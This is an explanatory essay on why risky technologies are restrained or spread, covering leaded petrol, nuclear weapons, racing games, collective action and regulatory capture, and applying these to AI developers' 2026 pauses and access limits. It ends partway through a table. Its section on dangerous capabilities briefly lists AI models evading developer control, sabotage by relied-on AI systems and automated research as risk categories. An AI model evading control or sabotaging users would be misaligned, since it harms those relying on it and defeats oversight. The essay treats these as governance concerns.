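# How economic and political power shapes the restraint of risky technologies, including AI

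## What it means to restrain a technology

Technological restraint means choosing not to develop, deploy or keep using a technology that someone could gain from, or choosing to develop or use it more slowly or within limits. Its counterpart is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms, people or states. Historians, economists and political scientists have long disagreed about why some harmful inventions disappear while others spread. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence because the leading developers warn that some of their models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

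Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, helped to create the technologies in two of the best-known cases, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed on a treaty to cut them. Leaded petrol lasted far longer. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, eleven workers at factories making the lead additive died soon after sales began in the 1920s, and researchers realised as early as the 1950s that the exhaust was toxic too. Yet Our World in Data lists no complete ban on the fuel before Japan's in 1986, and drivers in Algeria could buy it until 2021.

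Knowledge of the harm cannot by itself explain why leaded petrol stayed in use while CFCs were phased out. The Romans knew that lead could kill, but hardly anybody suspected CFCs before the 1970s. The makers' profits, governments' wishes, pressure from rivals or the strength of the opposition must also have played a part.

### Where restraint acts, and in what form

A technology can be stopped or slowed at several stages. Scientists and their funders can choose not to pursue a line of research. A firm or a state can decline to develop a working version, or stop partway through. It can also decide not to release a finished product, or withdraw one already in use, as happened with leaded petrol. A government can also allow a technology at home but ban its export.

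OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back at the development stage in the summer of 2026. It was alarmed by a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by early evidence that a coming model named Astra might be exceptionally good at cyberattack. The company reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller ones had shown more about how the model behaves.

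Its competitor Anthropic restrains deployment. According to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers that model only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. The US government placed export controls on two earlier Anthropic models, ordering the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those it employed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The controls began on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted them about three weeks later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

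Timing affects how hard it is to restrain a technology. Before development, few people have money or habits invested in it, but nobody can yet show that it does harm. By the time there is evidence of harm, a whole industry may depend on the technology.

Restraint also varies in strictness. A ban forbids the technology to everyone, while a delay, like OpenAI's, only postpones it. Licensing allows it only for those who meet set conditions. Operators of nuclear power stations, for example, need a regulator's permission. Limits on access, like Anthropic's, keep the technology in use but restrict who can use it.

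Voluntary abstention needs no law at all, but it is fragile when rivals carry on. Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It has dropped that promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". (A company that sells the models has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the logic does not depend on who states it.)

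Deciding what counts as restraint is difficult. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal researcher Matthijs Maas uses the word narrowly, to mean withholding a technology indefinitely, which he distinguishes from delaying it. Some of the delays he describes involved no real decision. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases look deliberate, such as the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. Some cases are less clear. Backers of nuclear-powered aircraft gave them up partly because they were dangerous and partly because they cost too much.

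Maas suspects that people dismiss too many abandoned technologies as ones that would never have worked. He adds that unbuilt machines leave fewer traces than built ones, which makes restraint look rarer than it has been. He is probably right about the traces, but people can also overcount restraint. Any long list of abandoned projects will include some that nobody could have gained from, and dropping those took no restraint.

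### Who bears the harm and who has a say

Drivers who bought leaded petrol got a smoother engine and oil companies got paid, but the children who breathed the exhaust had no part in the sale. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Neither buyer nor seller has to count it, so they may keep trading even when the total harm exceeds the total benefit. UNEP quotes an estimate that bans on leaded petrol save 1.2 million lives a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar problem in AI, where developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create.

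The victims of a risky technology often don't demand a stop because their interest is diffuse, meaning that many people each have a small stake and don't organise easily. Its makers often have a concentrated interest, a large stake held by a few people who can organise easily. Innospec, the last maker of the lead additive, had enough at stake in its market to bribe officials in Indonesia and Iraq, and pleaded guilty in 2010. For a parent in Jakarta, petrol additives were one of many worries.

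State demand is a government's desire for a technology, for war, policing, revenue or prestige. It lay behind every nuclear weapons programme of the last century. A government that wants to restrain something needs institutional capacity, meaning the knowledge, staff, legal powers and independence to make and enforce rules. When UNEP and its partners began helping African governments update their air-quality standards, many of those standards still dated from colonial times.

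Restraining a technology is easier when a substitute can do the same work without the same harm. Unleaded petrol was one such substitute, although UNEP first had to publish a study, as part of its campaign, to counter the belief that unleaded petrol damaged engines. Restraint is harder when a technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, because a government that outlaws one use may lose the other. A nuclear reactor, for example, can power a city or make plutonium for a bomb.

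Agreements between rivals also need verification, which means checking that the parties keep their word. The usual precedent is START, the series of nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that both sides accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust, and argues that something similar could work for AI.

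### How developers build, run and release AI models

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what any current model can do. The cutoff for "near" is a matter of choice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets it at a year behind the best models on broad tests of ability. The paper acknowledges that a specialised model could score poorly on such tests and still be dangerous in its own field.

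Lawmakers have mostly measured AI by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. A training threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds none that attaches a duty to running a model.

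That matters because training a model and running it differ so much in scale. In training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after the model's mistakes. The first main stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means passing an input through weights that no longer change.

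A common rule of thumb estimates how much more computation it takes to train a model than to produce one answer. Let N be the number of parameters used for each token (a word or a fragment of one), D the number of tokens in the training data, and T the number of tokens in an answer. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six because it also has to correct the parameters. Training therefore takes roughly 6ND operations and an answer roughly 2NT, a ratio of 3D/T. With 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14, so training takes 60 billion times as many operations.

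The minimum hardware needed to run a single copy of a model depends mostly on memory. Barnett puts the weights of the top downloadable models at around one terabyte. A current high-end AI chip holds between 100 and 300 gigabytes, so four to ten chips can hold them, compared with the 10,000 or 100,000 he gives for training. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute per question. Serving millions of customers still takes enormous data centres, but a thief or a small state may want only one copy.

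Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' own machines, and customers use them over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish this from open source because most such releases leave out the training data and training code. Outsiders benefit from open weights because they can inspect the model, adapt it to neglected languages, and run it without sending private data to anyone. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see this happen or take back the weights.

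Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. Their statement that nobody can close a model again after release carries some weight, because Z.AI has every reason to play the problem down. They argue that at the frontier the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest models need costly hardware and skilled staff. Barnett is more pessimistic and expects that a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a criminal gang could obtain ten chips even though most individuals could not.

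Open models are also not far behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that lag holds, restraint by the closed developers alone would delay the spread of such capabilities by only months.

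### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Dangerous capabilities are abilities of AI models that could cause large-scale harm, or that could speed the development of models that do. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for such harm at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion worth of property, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to the bill. The causes listed in the law include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

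OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers much the same risks under four headings: cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. OpenAI admits that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. For the other three, it defines tiers by what a model can do. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. That is a weaker claim than saying that tests showed Astra had reached it, and developers choose this wording deliberately, to err on the side of caution when tests are inconclusive.

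Anthropic's policy also covers chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. It has a separate threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would treat as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly tied to such automation. The worry, which Barnett shares, is that such a model could quickly produce a successor that hurts people, even if it doesn't hurt anyone directly itself.

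These lists come largely from the companies that build and sell the models, and those companies also run most of the tests. Governments have begun to write the categories into law, but they still depend heavily on what the companies choose to measure.

### Four explanations and where they part

Scholars who stress competition argue that a state or firm that holds back gives its rivals an advantage, so useful technologies spread even when they are dangerous. Others focus on industry and expect a harmful product to survive until its makers can give it up without a loss, or even at a profit. A third group focuses on rulers and other incumbents, meaning people or firms whose income or power depends on the present arrangement. In this view, a ruler blocks an innovation if he fears it will make him more likely to lose power (the political replacement effect), and promotes those that strengthen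 the regime. A final group emphasizes norms, scientists and the public, who can sometimes make a valuable technology too shameful or too costly to keep.

These accounts often agree, but they differ on two questions. The first is whether a harmful product is withdrawn only if its producers gain. A clear case of firms giving up a profitable product under public pressure would count against the industry account. The second is whether states will give up a strategic advantage. Maas notes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This seems to count against the competition account, unless those governments could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead.

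People also disagree about when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for proof may allow serious harm.

Some doubt that anyone can control AI. Barnett thinks governments still can, as long as most of the chips are in a few large data centres and nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Maas, who is otherwise more hopeful about restraint than most, grants that AI lacks several features that helped restrain past technologies. No single institution owns it, and it becomes profitable long before it reaches its most dangerous form.

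## The view that competition makes useful technologies spread

Scholars who stress competition argue that a single rival that adopts a useful technology puts pressure on everyone else to adopt it, even if no one is greedy or reckless. If a country refuses a weapon or machine that makes its neighbour stronger, the neighbour may eventually conquer it, outproduce it or frighten it into adopting the technology too.

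### Military-economic adaptationism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, set out a careful version of this view in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. He was responding to a long debate over technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s came close to treating technology as if it had a will. Their critics, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely and found people arguing, making choices and running into dead ends. Dafoe thinks the critics were right about the details but wrong to dismiss the larger patterns.

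Dafoe made the argument again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He said that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that a new technology opens, in response to an old slogan against determinism that technology merely opens a door. In his account, a new technology makes new ways of living possible, and at first each group can adopt it or ignore it. But every way of living needs resources, so groups end up competing for them, and over a long enough period they also face the threat of war. If one group adopts the technology and grows richer or stronger, the others can either copy it or gradually lose resources to it. Either way, most of the remaining groups will be using the technology.

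Most of this happens without a battle. Governments and firms anticipate defeat and adapt beforehand, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. That makes the mechanism hard to observe. A historian who reads a minister's letters may find only a belief in national greatness, and can't easily tell whether the belief drove the decision or whether the minister had simply absorbed the threat. (It also makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any decision to adopt something can count as anticipation.)

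Dafoe limits the claim to large areas and long periods. Within one laboratory or decade, ideas and personalities can matter a great deal. He compares the dispute to one about waves, in which people who study ripples credit the wind and someone who measures water levels around the world notices the moon's influence.

The claim also depends on how intense the competition is, because a country that feels safe can refuse a technology for longer. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should leave more room for choice, but he adds that governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary.

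Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the Japanese forgot the technology, which is probably too strong, since many villages kept matchlocks to drive off animals. The policy lasted for about two centuries, partly because Japan was protected by the sea. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques.

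Japan is an unusually clear example because the pressure came from outside and everyone could see it. It also shows that the theory is compatible with long periods of restraint, since Japan's lasted about eight generations even though, on Dafoe's account, it had to end eventually.

Dafoe's British example is less convincing. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy. It moved to a national grid when the extra cost of local stations became too great. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had set up a board in 1926 to build the grid, so peacetime economics probably mattered more than war.

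### Why two states race when both would rather not

A game with two states, A and B, illustrates the logic. Each state chooses whether to hold back from a risky technology or race to build it. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

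If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Promises alone don't solve the problem. A expects to gain 2 by racing if it believes B's promise to restrain, and 1 if it thinks B is lying, so it has reason to race either way. Anthropic had promised to limit risk whatever its competitors did, and its reason for dropping that promise has the same structure, with firms in place of states.

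This result depends on the payoff of 5 for racing alone. If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner has rushed out something that may harm the winner too, A does better to restrain if it expects B to restrain (3 against 2), but still does better to race if it expects B to race. If p is the chance that B races, restraint is worth 3(1 − p) to A on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so A should restrain as long as p is below one half. Two states can then race only because each fears the other will, and anything that lets each see what the other is doing would help.

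So people who think an AI race is inevitable and those who think it is a tragic misunderstanding may agree on the logic of competition but disagree about what the winner gets.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a bolder claim about the long run, which he calls the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about capabilities, and several technologies may provide the same one. For example, airships and aeroplanes both let people cross an ocean by air.

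Bostrom argues that when funders neglect a line of research, they only delay the technology. General progress in instruments and understanding keeps making the research easier, until even a tiny effort succeeds or someone reaches the same capability by another route. Dafoe describes something similar in AI. The basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them very useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with them, and somebody was bound to find out how well they worked.

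Bostrom himself describes two ways the conjecture could fail. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even while other research continues. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second, so the conjecture comes close to assuming what the competition view has to prove. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it isn't refuted if people have left a technology alone for fifty years, because they might still build it later.

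The conjecture also doesn't imply that people will use everything they can make. Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability doesn't determine how, or even whether, anyone uses it. The conjecture is compatible with delay, licensing and limits on access, which are most of what governments and AI companies are trying.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg looks at how past bans turned out. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy and online trade was growing. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to hide, when many people badly want it, and when many parties have a say. They can work when the equipment is large and visible, or when hardly anyone wants the technology. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

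His findings fit the competition view fairly well, but they suggest that restraint depends on how easily someone can go ahead unnoticed, as well as on the incentive to do so. Sandberg worries that somebody will sooner or later develop a deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide, even if it is illegal, because any large population contains a few outliers.

### Wanting a technology is not enough to get it

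The discussion so far concerns the motive to adopt a technology. Researchers who study diffusion have asked who adopts one once it exists, and how fast.

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the standard description of how innovations spread in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He sorted adopters by how early they act. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent are early adopters, the next 34 per cent are the early majority, the next 34 per cent are the late majority, and the last 16 per cent are laggards. The total share of adopters over time follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

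A simple model in which people adopt a technology after contact with its users produces the same shape. If p is the share of the population that has adopted, new adoption is proportional to p(1 − p), the rate at which users meet non-users. Adoption is therefore about 25 times faster when half the population has adopted than when 1 per cent has.

But this model assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology. Many real adoption curves flatten out early, and some of the clearest examples are military technologies.

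In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory. He argues that adopting a major military innovation requires money, mainly for the cost of each unit, and what he calls organisational capital, the ability to change doctrine, training and careers to suit a new way of fighting. Under this theory, the more of either an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it.

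To adopt aircraft carriers, a navy has to pay for the ship, the aircraft and the escorts, and then learn a way of fighting very different from battleship warfare. Most navies decided against it. Some relied on an alliance with the United States, and many more bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a fraction of the price. Buying these weapons was also a response to competition, and it gave navies a cheaper alternative to the two options in Dafoe's account, in which a laggard must either copy or lose.

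Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganisation, because even a crude bomb changes how other states behave. Horowitz therefore expects cost to be the main obstacle, but one that shrinks as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience. A state can also spread the cost over many years. Many states that could have built a bomb still preferred to rely on American nuclear protection.

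*Book Review*, a critical essay on Horowitz in the Yale Review of International Studies, points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies. This case is awkward for Horowitz. Someone who stresses motive would say that a state will find the money if it wants a weapon badly enough. Horowitz can reply that costs had fallen and that North Korea spread the work over decades. He doesn't deny that motives matter, but he claims they aren't sufficient.

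The same essay criticises Horowitz's treatment of organisational capital more strongly. He judges it in armed forces by how broadly they define their task, how much they spend on experiments, and how long it has been since a change of regime or a lost war. He assumes that older organisations are more rigid, though an old one may have survived because it adapts well. He also never quite defines organisational capital itself, which risks a circular argument in which an analyst decides that a state had the capacity because it succeeded.

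Horowitz's statistical evidence has its own problems. It concerns suicide bombing, which costs little but forces a group to change how it recruits and trains. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he found that groups founded before the tactic appeared in the early 1980s were less likely to adopt it. He also describes how al-Qaeda, which had money, weapons and willing members, still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998.

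Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object to how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted the group's founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year counts as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted the tactic, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have formed in order to use it, in which case youthful flexibility would not explain why they adopted it.

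Horowitz also treated every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to, though some may not have wanted to. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the army that each group was fighting. The age effect was then no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that the relevant comparison is between groups founded before the tactic's debut and those founded after it, but this doesn't address motive.

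Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation limits the spread of military innovations in general, and say that their own work on drones found the same. Their criticism also doesn't undermine the carrier case. But Horowitz lacks a good way to measure capacity before knowing who adopted an innovation.

### What the first mover gains

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding extends the argument from weapons to whole economies. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they change most industries. He argues that countries overtake one another by spreading such a technology widely, and that inventing it first or dominating the high-profile industry around it matters much less.

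Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss Ding's historical cases. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through its factories. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, and on the older theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, because American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely. Ding attributes the difference to skills, above all a large supply of ordinary engineers. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI.

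If Ding is right, the payoff of 5 in the racing game is too high, at least for economic gains. A country that reaches the frontier a year early gains little if its hospitals and small manufacturers take twenty years to use what it invented. It would therefore lose little by pausing at the frontier, but a lot by keeping a useful technology out of the wider economy. This is fairly hopeful for anyone who wants to restrain only the most dangerous models.

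Ding's argument explains productivity growth over decades, so it doesn't carry over to every kind of advantage. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's power grid could be useful to an army within a week, even if no small manufacturer ever uses it. Wei and Solingen, two contributors to the roundtable, also ask whether AI might be a special case, since it could speed its own spread by replacing workers.

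Another contributor, Daniel Drezner, complains that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can say beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. He also finds it "devoid of politics". Ding says little about who loses when a technology spreads, and losers sometimes have the power to stop it.

### The argument applied to AI

People who apply the competition view to AI in 2026 mostly reason from the motive to race and say less about capacity. *The Innovation Trap*, a typical essay published in Quillette in March, argues that societies reward innovation and punish restraint, that technologies always spread, and that nobody can withdraw them afterwards. It concludes that a global ban on AI would be unenforceable even if governments could negotiate one.

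The essay's main historical evidence is that the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb within four years and that nine states now have nuclear weapons. But nine is a small number for a very useful weapon that is eighty years old. The essay's better argument is that AI chips circulate far more freely than enriched uranium, and that a trained model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, writes in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, June 2026) that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should certainly try to regulate it, but that they will probably fail. These views are consistent, because an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth making if it has few downsides and success would prevent a catastrophe.

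Wolf takes part of his diagnosis from the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few American companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks the US government leaves the companies alone largely because it fears China, and that they can't be controlled without an agreement between the two countries. Wolf suggests that the two governments negotiate a kind of disarmament treaty for AI. In the game's terms, they would be trying to move together from 1 each to 3 each, since neither gains by moving alone.

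American policy fits Ferguson's description in at least one respect. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order that sought to override state AI laws in the name of national competitiveness. It is hard to know how much rivalry with China explains the order, because companies that dislike state laws would make the same argument even if China had no AI industry.

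The idea has supporters in China too. Peking University's *What can be governed in AI and what won't be* (2025), an essay first published in China Daily, says that regulators who resist forces such as technological progress do so at great cost and often fail. It still favours regulation, as long as regulators weigh costs against benefits and accept what they can no longer reverse.

A strict version of the view has trouble explaining some of what AI companies have done. OpenAI paused training for two weeks with competitors close behind it. The pause was a small sacrifice, and the company had its own security to consider. But in the simple game, neither side would pause alone, even briefly, so either the payoffs differ from those in the table or the players care about more than winning.

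### The technologies nobody hears about

A more general objection is that, as Maas points out, technologies that nobody built leave less evidence than those that spread, and historians have only recently begun to catalogue them.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 technologies would each have given somebody an advantage, and 60 spread while 40 were abandoned early. If historians know of all 60 that spread but only four of the 40 that were abandoned, they will conclude that 94 per cent of useful technologies spread, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

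Diffusion researchers know this problem from their own field, where Rogers warned of a "pro-innovation bias" toward studying innovations that caught on. Horowitz found an instance in research on terrorism. The political scientist Robert Pape had studied only groups that used suicide bombing and concluded that foreign occupation drove them to it. When Horowitz added groups that never did, occupation probably no longer predicted which groups would use it.

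A test of this view can exclude abandoned technologies that were useless, as long as it doesn't assume they were useless because they were abandoned. A fair test would start with technologies that well-informed people at the time expected to give an advantage and follow all of them, including those that were abandoned or failed.

Dafoe's choice of Japan has a similar weakness. He was right to look for a society that had resisted the pressure to adopt a technology, but Japan's resistance ended when it faced foreign cannon. A country that gave up a useful technology and never suffered for it would be much harder to find.

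## The view that industry interests decide

A government that bans a harmful product takes income away from the people who sell it. Economists who focus on industry argue that these people can often stop the ban, or shape it to suit themselves, because each of them has a lot at stake while the public's interest is spread thinly across many people.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson made the basic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many political thinkers had assumed that people who share an interest will get together to promote it. Olson thought this was wrong for large groups. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing, so each member does better by leaving the work to others. Unless the group is small or something compels its members, he wrote, "rational, self-interested individuals will not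 act to achieve their common or group interests". According to Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how groups share resources, this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". (The name is too strong, since plenty of people give money to environmental groups, but the argument only needs most people not to.)

Suppose a ban on a chemical would cost its only producer $100 million a year and save 100 million people $2 each. The ban is worth having, because the public gains $200 million and the producer loses $100 million. But the producer would pay up to $100 million a year to prevent it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon learning about the chemical to save $2.

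Making it cheap to take part doesn't help much. Suppose the ban's supporters need $10 million for a campaign, or 10 cents from each of 100 million people. Counting one year's savings of $2, a supporter gains from giving 10 cents only if it raises the chance of a ban by more than 5 percentage points, since 5 per cent of $2 is 10 cents. One contribution among 100 million can't do that, and the supporter would save the $2 anyway if the others paid. The producer, however, gains from spending $1 million on lobbying if it lowers the chance of a ban by more than 1 percentage point.

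Industries have free riders too. If ten equal firms shared the $100 million loss, a firm that spent $1 million on its own would break even only if it lowered the chance of a ban by 10 percentage points. But ten firms can easily see which of them hasn't paid. In the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson says small groups can use selective incentives to make members contribute. These are rewards or penalties aimed at individual members, such as a trade association's refusal to share useful information with firms that don't pay their dues.

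The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a small part of a large group may gain enough to act on its own. If one insurance company also stood to save $30 million a year from the ban, it could pay for the whole $10 million campaign and still profit. Whether anyone funds the campaign therefore depends on how evenly the benefits are spread as well as how large they are.

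### Using the law against rivals

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied similar reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. Most economists then saw regulation as a remedy for market failures. Stigler argued that firms would try to use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. As a rule, he wrote, the industry obtains the regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase there.

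Stigler argued that an industry may want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes, or fixed prices. Subsidies are often less attractive than they look, because they draw in new firms that want a share. He used this point to explain American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Cash payments of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share them with newcomers.

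Politicians go along with this because of the same imbalance in stakes. A member of Congress who denies ten large industries their favours makes ten well-funded enemies and can't count on the gratitude of voters who barely noticed.

Stigler's best evidence comes from limits on trucks, which were then a new technology. In the 1920s, better engines and roads let trucks compete with railways for freight between cities, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

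Stigler then compared all 48 states. Trucks threatened railways mainly on short hauls, so he expected stricter weight limits where the average rail haul was short. He found that the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul. Limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better, and the three factors together explained about half of the differences between states. This fits his theory, but long rail hauls are typical of large, sparsely populated states, which may have had other reasons to allow heavy trucks.

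Stigler's other test was much weaker. He tested whether states licensed 11 occupations, from barbers to vets, earlier where the occupation had more members or was more concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he said that the results weren't robust.

### Do incumbents slow new technologies?

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) carried out the most ambitious test of the idea that incumbents delay new technologies. They had no direct measure of lobbying for most countries and periods, so they looked for a pattern that lobbying would produce and other causes probably wouldn't.

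The model starts with a lawmaker who can impose heavy regulation on a new technology. Each period in office is worth b to the lawmaker, and forcing the regulation through brings an immediate loss of S. After regulating, the lawmaker gives future periods a weight of β, which falls below 1 if voters may punish the decision. Over three periods, leaving the technology alone is worth 3b, while regulating it is worth b(1 + 2β) − S plus whatever the maker of the old technology pays. The lawmaker will therefore regulate if that payment is at least 2b(1 − β) + S.

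If b is 10, S is 1 and β is 0.9, the price is 3. If voters are more vigilant, so that β is 0.5, the price rises to 11. The old producer will pay if one more period of sales is worth that much. But if the new technology is so much better that customers would buy it despite the regulation, the old producer has no reason to pay anything.

If this is right, technologies that are only somewhat better than their predecessors should spread slowly where institutions make lawmakers easy to influence, while technologies that are vastly better, or that have no predecessor, should be largely unaffected. Comparing the two groups tests this and also deals with a serious problem, that democracies differ from dictatorships in wealth, education and much else. Those differences would affect the spread of most technologies, but there is no obvious reason they should matter more for the ones with a close predecessor.

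The data cover 20 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001, including ways of spinning cotton and making steel, telephones, cars, aircraft and personal computers. Comin and Hobijn searched histories of technology to decide which had close predecessors. They counted the telegraph as a close predecessor of the telephone, which was on average only about three times as fast for the tasks they compared. They found no close predecessor for the telegraph itself, which cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Freight railways had a close predecessor only in countries with canals.

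They used four measures of how easily an industry could buy protection. Democracy and effective courts should make it harder, while military rule and an independent legislature should make it easier, the latter because legislators answer to nobody above them when they grant a favour. The table shows the difference between each measure's effect on technologies with a close predecessor and its effect on other technologies. The estimates come from the 2006 revision of the working paper and use institutional data with a five-year lag.

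| Institution | Change | Extra effect on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
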